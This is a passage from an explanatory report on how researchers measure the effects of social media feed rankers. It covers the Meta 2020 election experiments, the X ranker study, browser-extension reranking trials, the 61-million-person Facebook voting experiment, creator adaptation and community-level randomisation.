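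The number of people involved also matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that showing that a platform's power is large may require applying a change to everyone at once. Creators are unlikely to change what they make if only 1% of their audience has a different feed.

### What outsiders can estimate

| Method | What it estimates | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What a loop could do under assumed behaviour | Anyone with suitable data |
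| Separating a ratings log | Rough share of ratings that a recommender influenced | Anyone with a full log |
| Browser extension | How exposure changes clicks | Outsiders with volunteers |
| Test accounts | How clicks change later exposure | Outsiders |
| Noise in predictions | Loop gain for predictions | The platform |
| Holdout with separate models | Loop gain for what users see | The platform |

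Outsiders can't run either of the last two methods, but they can estimate each link in the loop separately and multiply the estimates. Suppose volunteers with a browser extension make 0.1 more clicks for each extra cycling post they see, and test accounts get 2 more cycling posts for each extra click. The estimated gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

This estimate is probably too low for many feeds. A few test accounts barely change a model that learns from millions of people, so they measure only how the model responds to one user's history. In the holdout example, that response accounted for a third of the total gain. The estimate could be too high if the test accounts are new, because a single click may count for more when the ranker has almost no other data about the user.

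An outside rater should therefore treat the product as a rough estimate of the personal part of the loop and ask the platform for data on the rest. Vetted researchers may be able to get the results of past holdouts under the Digital Services Act. The most useful details to request are whether the groups shared training data, exactly what the platform froze, and how long the test ran.

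## Measuring effects on users by changing their feeds

A ranker can reach a billion people, be highly selective and have a strong feedback loop without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether it changes minds, researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Most of the large experiments concern American politics, and many measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a "feeling thermometer", a rating scale from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

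### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of outside academics planned experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block the results, but Meta helped choose the questions. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's control of the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

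Three of the experiments changed what the feed showed, each for about three months:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one. Their data cover more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to Ingram, a journalist.
- A second experiment removed most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Iyer writes that 193,880 Facebook users had agreed to take part in the research.
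- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, they pushed down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, as estimated by Facebook's own software.

The three changes had very different effects on the political mix of people's feeds:

| Share of what people saw on Facebook | Usual ranking | Newest first | No reshares | Like-minded sources pushed down |
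|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

Only the last change seriously tested the idea that people live in echo chambers. It cut the number of like-minded posts an average participant saw from 143 a day to 92. The newest-first feed slightly reduced posts from both sides, but it also made people spend much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half.

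None of the three changes had a measurable effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues or political knowledge. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, removing reshares reduced how much political news people saw and how much they knew about the news, but didn't significantly change their opinions. The effect on knowledge is uncertain because it disappears when the researchers weight the results to represent Facebook users in general.

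Nyhan and colleagues tested for effects on eight attitudes, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. They also looked for effects within groups, such as strong conservatives or people with little interest in politics, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant. A related study, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for six weeks and also found no effects.

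"No measurable effect" does not rule out a small one. The results are consistent with an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on some of these attitudes. The range of possible effects is narrower for affective polarisation, because the experiment on like-minded sources could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 in its sample.

### The emergency changes to the ranker

Meta changed its ranker during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes meant to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. *Science*, which had published the original study, published the criticism as a letter in September 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*).

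In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the ordinary ranker's share would have been about 22% lower than the newest-first feed's, instead of 41% lower (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78).

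This correction is only rough, because the drop began around election day, nearly six weeks into a 13-week experiment, and so can't have affected the whole period. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by anyone with at least two reports against them. In the other direction, a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect.

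The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranker protects people from misinformation, but it doesn't show an effect on attitudes, where the experiment had a null result. The experiment compared a newest-first feed with an unusually cautious ranker, so it doesn't show how a newest-first feed would compare with the ordinary ranker. The other two experiments probably have less of this problem, because both groups in each used the ranker and presumably got the same emergency changes.

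*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a news report reposted on Slashdot, states that no correction to the paper was warranted. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing. But the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes happened or what each one did. A rater reading about any experiment on a live platform should ask for a log of changes made to the ranker during it.

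### Switching X's ranker on and off

The Meta experiments took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave the ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In summer 2023 they recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. About 76% were using the ranked For You feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the experiment. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

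Some people had to switch and others stayed where they were, which gives two experiments in one:

| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranker on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans favour | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
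| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |

Only the five effects in the first column are statistically significant. The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

The "on" results come from about 1,200 people, so they are imprecise. The 95% range for the first row is 0.7 to 8.7 points. Switching the ranker on moved a combined index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21. The "off" results come from about 3,800 people and are more precise. The published figures imply a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the same index, so switching the ranker off didn't undo a shift of 0.12.

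The likely explanation is that people follow accounts that the ranker shows them and keep following them afterwards. The ranker showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues then looked at what these people's *chronological* feeds would contain. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation showed that a ranker can shape the chronological feed in this way, and this seems to have happened in the X experiment.

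The two groups may also have differed in ways that affect how they respond. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the adjustment couldn't account for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a dislike of letting software choose for you. The shift also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. It would therefore be wrong to treat 4.7 points as the effect of X's ranker on a typical American, or even a typical X user.

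### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only users' exposure to hostile or antidemocratic content. A language model checked each political post in a user's feed for eight kinds of this content, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperating with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

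The 1,256 participants used X on a desktop computer for ten days in summer 2024 with a browser extension installed. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts to the feed in another. Each experiment had its own participants and control group.

| Experiment | People | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% range |
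|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The two changes were independent and went in opposite directions, so a fluke is less likely, although both ranges come close to zero. The ranges are also too wide to show whether adding hostile posts has a larger effect than removing them. Anger and sadness moved by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the final survey. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

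Most participants didn't notice that the extension had done anything, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The bigger limit is that all of them identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. A ranker probably has less effect on the feelings of someone who uses X to follow football.

### Five alternative rankers over six months

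Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. Their browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition:

| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
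|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, and lowered insults, outrage and personal attacks | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
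| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates point towards less polarisation. Together, the rankers reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations (rounded to 0.03 in the paper's abstract). On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Part of that came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

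Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees and suggest that the results may be replicating. The comparison is loose because Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Still, both experiments found small changes in the same direction, and the second lasted about 25 times as long. People usually take around three months to adjust to a new ranker, so six months should be long enough for any novelty effect to wear off.

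The statistical evidence is modest. The pooled result is significant at the 5% level, and it is one of ten main outcomes. Even if the rankers had no effect on anything, we would expect, on average, one false positive in every two studies with ten outcomes. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

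Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, a little over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed.

The results on time spent are more surprising. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If a ranker already maximises attention, any other ranking should reduce it. X's ranker apparently didn't maximise it, so at least some platforms could probably polarise people less without losing their attention.

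### YouTube and short feeds in a laboratory

Video platforms need a different design, because people watch one video after another and each choice affects the next suggestion. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2024 study of YouTube used what they call counterfactual bots. Two automated accounts first build up identical viewing histories, using a real person's record. One bot then keeps watching what the person watched, while the other follows the recommendations. If the first ends up with more partisan videos than the second, the person's choices must account for the difference. Gauthier and colleagues count this among several studies of YouTube and Google search that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

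A bot has no opinions, though, so it can show only what a recommender offers. Liu and colleagues tested people in experiments published in 2025. Their paper's title reports "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube. Stray and colleagues group these with experiments on simulated platforms, which may not reflect how people behave on real ones. The results are good evidence against the popular idea that a few recommendations turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist, but much weaker evidence about the effects of watching recommended videos every evening for five years.

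Even short exposures can affect beliefs. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 1,000 Americans gave their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts and gave their beliefs again. Feeds that favoured posts popular with the reader's own political side led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. People also rated those feeds as more insightful. But the conditions were close to ideal for finding a change, because people answered the same question just before and just after reading three posts on the subject. On a real feed, those might be three posts out of 150, followed by posts on unrelated subjects.

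### Why the results differ

Past exposure best explains the contrast between the Meta experiments and the X experiment. Everyone in the Meta experiments had already used the ranked feed, often for years. If the ranker had changed their opinions or the accounts they followed, the treatment and control groups both started with those changes. On X, Gauthier and colleagues could detect the ranker's effects only because a quarter of their participants had been avoiding it. Even those participants had probably used it at some time, so the experiment may underestimate the effect on a new user.

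Past exposure can't be the whole explanation. Piccardi's participants also had plenty of it, yet removing hostile posts made them warmer towards the other party within a week. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

The experiments also changed very different numbers of posts. In the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, the average participant saw 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day. Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and about 17 of them (10.6%) were hostile. Removing 91% of those means roughly 15 fewer a day. "Uncivil" and "hostile" have different definitions, but a difference of this size could easily explain why only one of the experiments changed how people felt about the other party.

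Part of that difference comes from the platforms. Politics made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with 32% for Piccardi's participants on X, so even a drastic change to the order of a Facebook feed mostly replaces nonpolitical posts with other nonpolitical posts.

The results also depend on when each experiment ran, and none of them describes a feed that anyone sees today. The Meta experiments took place during an election with emergency changes in force, and Gauthier's experiment took place in the first year after Elon Musk bought X. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants. Facebook's feed has also changed since the Meta experiments, according to the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

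Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare the same outcomes. Neither the Meta experiments nor Gauthier's found that switching between ranked and chronological feeds had a measurable effect on affective polarisation. On X, opinions about issues in the news did change. Someone can decide that immigration matters more than they used to think without liking Democrats any less. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that survey measures of stable attitudes generally don't change after short-term changes to a product.

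Experiments with the browser extensions probably understate the effects of a platform changing its ranker for everyone. The extensions work only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. If someone spends 10 minutes a day on the altered desktop feed and 40 minutes on the ordinary phone feed, the experiment changes a fifth of what they see. If effects grew in proportion to time, the full effect would be five times as large as the measured one, although the first few minutes could well matter most. Experiments with extensions also don't measure effects beyond the treated user, such as creators changing what they post.

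### The case for users' own choices

Many researchers doubt that ranking affects politics much, and the evidence gives them reasonable support. People choose their friends and the Pages they follow, and those choices determine most of what a feed can show. When Nyhan and colleagues ranked like-minded posts lower in people's feeds, people became more likely to react to the ones they still saw and less likely to react to posts from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what we see on social media may reflect our identity more than it shapes our views.

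Ranking may work against echo chambers. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a blog post by the researcher solomonmg, Guess and colleagues' supplementary results show that Facebook's ranked feed had less political content from like-minded sources than a newest-first feed did. The ranked feed had more like-minded content overall (53.7% compared with 48.1%), so the extra must have been mostly nonpolitical, perhaps posts from close friends who happen to vote the same way.

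The same post disputes a finding from another of the 2020 studies, that liberal and conservative news audiences became more separate after ranking. The pattern appears only when researchers classify whole websites rather than individual links. Classifying links seems better, since YouTube as a whole looks politically mixed even though many of its videos are one-sided.

The evidence on party loyalty supports the sceptics. No experiment that compared a platform's own ranker with a chronological feed found a measurable effect on which party people support or how they feel about the other one. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes more broadly that we may not be able to blame the algorithm for polarisation. That seems right on the narrower question of what happens when Facebook switches its ranker off for three months.

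The argument is weaker where it treats choice and ranking as competing explanations. Users choose whom to follow, but people on X made different choices when the ranker was on. A study that held followed accounts fixed and measured what ranking adds would count any follows caused by the ranker as the user's own choices. A record of people's choices also can't show what they would have chosen with a different feed, which a rater needs to know. Even if choices explained 95% of the variation in what people see, a ranker that shifted opinion through the other 5% would still have an influence worth measuring.

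Some experiments have removed the whole platform. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) describes a similar experiment in 2020, in which researchers paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to take part and some deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Self-reported votes for Trump fell slightly, but not by enough to pass the researchers' planned test. These experiments remove the followed accounts as well as the ranker, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They suggest that experiments that switch off only the ranker underestimate the platform's effects.

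### What a small shift means for 100 million people

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is far too small to notice in any one person. People often argue that it still matters on a large platform, based on the correct calculation that a small shift in everyone moves many people past any given threshold.

Suppose 100 million people hold some attitude to different degrees, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 2.28% of them, or 2.28 million people, score more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.03 standard deviations, anyone who started above 1.97 is now past the same point:

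extra people = 100 million × [P(Z > 1.97) − P(Z > 2)] = 100 million × (0.02442 − 0.02275) ≈ 167,000

Z is a person's original score in standard deviations from the average. An extra 167,000 people is roughly the population of a small city, and an increase of about 7% on the number already there.

The result depends heavily on where we draw the line:

| Line, in standard deviations above average | People past it before | Extra people after the shift | Increase |
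|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 million | 737,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.28 million | 167,000 | 7% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 14,000 | 10% |

These lines are arbitrary. A person who moves from 1.98 to 2.01 has hardly changed, and someone who wants an alarming number can choose a lower line. The calculation is useful only when a line marks a meaningful change, such as the point at which people stop voting or start threatening officials. Nobody has measured such a point for these attitudes.

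The direction of the attitude also matters. If the scale runs from very left-wing to very right-wing, a uniform shift to the right puts 167,000 more people past the line on the right and takes 157,000 away from the far left, so the total at the two extremes rises by only 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, but people probably differ a lot. If one person in ten moves by 0.3 standard deviations and the rest don't move at all, the average shift is still 0.03, but the number of extra people rises to about 218,000. If only people near the middle move, that number could be zero. We can't tell these cases apart from a survey average. Real attitudes also don't follow a bell curve exactly. Thermometer scores stop at 0 and 100, so someone who already gives the other party a 0 can't go any lower.

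The figure of 167,000 is not an estimate for Facebook, X or any other platform, because the 0.03 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is an average over five experimental rankers, three platforms and a group of American desktop users who kept an extension installed during an election. It is also a fall in polarisation compared with the platforms' own rankers, so applying it to 100 million people would put about 157,000 fewer people past the line. This doesn't show that the existing rankers put those people there, because a ranker that calms people down could reduce polarisation that came from somewhere else.

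The uncertainty in the number of people affected also grows with the audience. A pooled result that is significant only at the 5% level is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 0.05 standard deviations. Among 100 million people, that means anywhere from close to zero to about 280,000 extra people past the line. A null result that rules out only effects above 0.12 standard deviations is compatible with no extra people past the line or as many as 730,000. If a platform cites such a result as proof that its feed is harmless, a rater should ask for the range around the estimate before accepting the claim.

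## Measuring effects on creators and on other people

An experiment that changes one person's feed can measure the effect on that person, but not on their friends or on the people who write the posts.

Suppose a new ranker makes each user who has it 2 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, and each friend with the ranker adds 0.1 points, whether or not the user has it. Everyone has ten friends. If the platform gives the ranker to a random half of its users, people in both halves have about five friends with it. The signing rate rises by 2.5 points in the treated half and by 0.5 points in the other half, so the experiment measures an effect of 2 points, while giving the ranker to everyone would raise the rate by 3 points.

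Effects on creators are even easier to miss. Creators include newsrooms, political parties and advertisers as well as people who make videos. Few of them will adapt to a ranker that only a small share of their audience has. If a newspaper changes its headlines, readers with and without the new ranker both see the new headlines, so comparing the two groups shows no difference.

### The 61-million-person voting experiment

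Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, made the classic measurement of effects on friends. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, they randomly divided the American adults who opened Facebook into three groups:

| Group | People | What appeared at the top of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Social message | 60,055,176 | A reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it, and photos of up to six friends who had |
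| Informational message | 611,044 | The same, without the photos |
| Control | 613,096 | No message |

People who saw the photos were 2.08 percentage points more likely to click the button than people who saw the message without them. Because a click doesn't prove that someone voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voter records. Turnout was 0.39 points higher in the social message group than in the control group. The informational message had no measurable effect, which suggests that the friends' faces mattered.

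Measuring the effect on friends is harder, because friends resemble each other and often vote alike whatever Facebook does. Bond and colleagues solved this problem by assigning the social message at random, so whether someone's friend got it had nothing to do with what the two had in common. They then compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people in the control group.

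The researchers also needed to know how large a difference chance could produce. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but one person can be a friend of many others in the data. So they kept the friendships and votes the same, randomly reassigned who had received the message, and recalculated the effect many times. In the real data, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who got the message. In 95% of the reshuffled versions, the figure was between −0.181 and 0.174. Messages to friends who weren't close had no detectable effect on a person's voting.

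In total, the researchers estimate that the message added about 60,000 votes directly and 282,000 through close friends:

indirect effect ÷ direct effect = 282,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 4.7

An experiment that measured only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes.

### How reliable is the ratio?

Both estimates in the ratio are imprecise. Given its margin of error, the direct effect could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 111,000 votes. If the spread of the reshuffled results is a fair guide to the error in the estimate for close friends, they added roughly 86,000 to 478,000. The true ratio could easily be 2 or 10.

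It also depends on who counts as a close friend. Bond and colleagues counted the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook as close, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The average user had about ten such friends.

Only 1% of users were in the control group, which creates a less obvious problem. Someone with ten close friends had about a 10% chance that at least one of them was in it, and almost no chance that all ten were. The experiment therefore measured what happens when one friend out of ten doesn't get the message, and the researchers multiplied that effect by the number of friends. Their estimate of the total effect is too low if the tenth friend's reminder matters less than the first friend's, and too high if people don't vote until nearly all their friends do.

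Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with voter records for 15 million users:

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | +0.39 points | +0.24 points |
| Effect of each close friend who got the message | +0.224 points | +0.10 points |
| Close friends per person | About 10 | About 5 |
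| Votes added directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Votes added through close friends | 282,000 | 180,000 |
| Indirect ÷ direct | 4.7 | 2 |

The 2012 result is good evidence that the effect on friends was real, though three of the researchers worked on both experiments and some of their colleagues worked for Facebook. The direct effect was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. Phone notifications brought some people to Facebook who wouldn't otherwise have logged in that day, so to avoid a biased comparison, the researchers included everyone they had matched, even people who never logged in. This probably makes the effects look smaller.

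The replication tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories inside the feed about friends who had voted. Only the banner had a detectable effect on close friends. The stories, which are closer to what a ranker handles, had an estimated effect of 0.01 points per friend. They lacked the banner's button and polling-place link, so their position in the feed may not explain why no effect was detected. Both experiments tested a message that Facebook placed deliberately, so a rater shouldn't multiply a ranker's direct effect by 2 or 4.7. The experiments show that the indirect effect can be larger than the direct effect, and that a platform can measure it.

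Some critics objected that Facebook had influenced people without their informed consent. Tunick, in *Commentary to ‘Turning Virtual Public Spaces into Laboratories’*, thought the study was not ethically problematic on grounds of consent or privacy. Asking for consent would in any case not have covered everyone affected, because the experiment could lead people to vote even if they never saw the message.

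### Ranking as a selection environment

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026), Clementson argues that research on persuasion overlooks how ranking affects the supply of information. Rankers reward some messages more than others. People who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and thinks this explains how experiments can find little short-term persuasion while the risks remain serious.

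In the Meta experiments of 2020, people with the newest-first feed and people with the ranked feed read posts by many of the same creators, who had spent years writing for an audience that the ranker controlled. If the ranker had made those creators angrier, both groups saw their angrier posts, so comparing the groups would not fully measure that effect.

In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) applies a similar argument to politicians. Outrageous politicians get more attention and so succeed more often, even though nobody orders them to be outrageous. This can change politics even if no individual politician changes, because those who suit the medium rise and the others give up. A study that follows the same accounts for years would miss this, so a rater also needs to count who starts and stops posting.

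The argument's weakness is that it fits almost any result from an experiment on readers. A null result fits because the effect is supposed to be on what creators supply, and a positive result is also consistent because ranking can also persuade readers. Supporting the argument requires separate evidence that creators respond to what a ranker rewards, and do so enough to change what everyone sees.

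### Do creators adapt?

People seem to learn from likes. The Swaddle's *How Retweets and Likes on Social Media ‘Reward’ Moral Outrage* describes research by William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues, who found that when a user's outraged post got twice as many likes and retweets, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage afterwards. If every doubling has the same effect, ten times as many would lead to 7–10% more outrage. That is a modest change in one person, but it could matter across millions who post every day. People with politically moderate friends and followers were more sensitive to this feedback.

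These likes come from readers, and a ranker affects how many a post gets by changing how many people see it. The research therefore supports the claim that people learn from rewards, but it doesn't show how much of the reward comes from ranking.

Creators also act on guesses about the ranker. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators thought ranking favoured provocative content and adjusted their posts to match. Others thought toxic comments under a post helped it to spread. These beliefs can affect the supply of content even if they are wrong. If X stops rewarding angry replies, creators who don't notice may go on provoking them for months.

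The best-known political example comes from Facebook's internal documents. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, according to an internal report, one Polish party's social media team had estimated that the change shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This evidence comes directly from people who tailored their posts to the ranking, but it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the team may have found it easier to blame the algorithm than to admit to running a negative campaign.

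Creators' engagement doesn't always rise and fall with how much they post. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* cites evidence suggesting that engagement with local Republican parties' pages rose dramatically after the 2018 change, even though local Democratic parties posted more often. A rater who looked only at engagement might conclude that Republicans had started posting more.

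Recent field experiments are of limited help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down in participants' feeds for a week. It found no significant change in how many posts or replies participants wrote. We would expect this even if the selection argument were right, because the feeds of participants' followers stayed the same, so hostile posts earned participants as many likes as before.

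*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that made the content of some users' feeds more random. Users who had previously engaged with toxic posts shared fewer of them, but also shared fewer posts of every kind. They may have had less toxic material to pass on, picked up milder habits, or lost interest in the platform. We can't tell which from the drop in sharing alone.

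Clearer evidence shows that creators respond to money. When Weibo, a Chinese social network, began paying users to write notes correcting misinformation, the number of contributors and notes rose sharply, according to *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026). The quality of the notes stayed close to what the researchers would have expected without payment, but engagement per note fell below the expected level.

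Payment can also attract people who would otherwise not post about a subject. Soave (2026), in *Elon Musk Should Let Nikita Bier Fix Revenue Sharing on X*, describes accounts in Africa and Asia whose owners posed as American patriots because X shares advertising revenue from replies. Wang (2026), in the People's Daily commentary *什么内容被放大，是平台价值导向的直接投射* ("What gets amplified directly reflects a platform's values"), describes a similar trade in China, where accounts invented a rumour about shoppers stealing cooked food from a Sam's Club store to stir up regional hostility. Wang blames algorithms that give too much weight to interactions and to how many viewers finish a video. Both are opinion pieces, and neither separates the effect of ranking from that of advertising income. The two are hard to separate for many creators because their income depends on views, which depend on ranking.

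### Models of creators competing

Models show what could happen if creators responded fully to a ranker's rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyzes a model in which creators compete for recommendations from a platform that ranks by engagement. It proves that users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended content at random.

A simplified, made-up example shows how this can happen. Each creator has up to ten hours to make a video. Each hour of work on content adds 1 to the video's engagement and 1 to its value for viewers. Each hour of work on clickbait adds 3 to engagement but subtracts 1 from value. Viewers leave if the value falls below zero.

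| How the platform recommends | Hours on content | Hours on clickbait | Engagement | Value to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| At random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| By value | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under engagement ranking, creators spend five hours on clickbait, because a creator who spends less loses to one who spends five, and a creator who spends more drives viewers away. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to work hard, so they spend only the two hours they enjoy. Viewers still get more from these two-hour videos than from the five-hour clickbait.

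An experiment that changed a few viewers' feeds would give a misleading result. All existing videos would have a value of 0, so random recommendations would look no better than engagement ranking. The improvement would appear only once creators had changed what they make.

Ranking can also lead creators to make better content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that uses viewers' attention to reward creators, for instance by showing only content above a minimum quality. Some viewers see content that isn't worth their time, but their attention gives creators a reason to make better content, which benefits viewers who value it more. An experiment on individual feeds would measure the first group's wasted time but miss most of the second group's gain.

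Neither model estimates how strongly real creators respond. The toy case's result depends entirely on the assumption that clickbait earns three times as much engagement per hour as content does. If clickbait earned less than content, no creator would spend time on it.

### Randomising whole communities

A platform can change the ranker for whole towns instead of individuals. Most of a person's friends would then have the same ranker, so comparing towns would capture effects that pass between friends. This rarely happens when the platform assigns rankers person by person. Taylor and Eckles (2017) point out in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that if a coin flip decides each person's treatment, someone with ten friends has less than a 1% chance that all ten are treated.

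The main cost is precision. People in the same town read the same local news and resemble each other, so an extra person in a town adds less information than an extra town. The standard correction is:

effective sample = people ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of users per town and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 200 towns of 5,000 users and a ρ of only 0.01, a million users give about as much statistical precision as 19,600 individually randomized users. The smallest effect that an experiment of that size could reliably detect is about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.027 that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found.

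Effects also spread from one place to another. *Using Exposure Mappings as Side Information in Experiments with Interference* (Choi, 2018) describes a 1998 deworming trial in Kenya in which researchers found 141 infections in treated schools and 506 in untreated ones. But pupils at treated schools could catch worms from pupils at untreated schools nearby, so treating every school might have cut infections further. Online friendships probably cross town borders even more easily than worms spread between schools.

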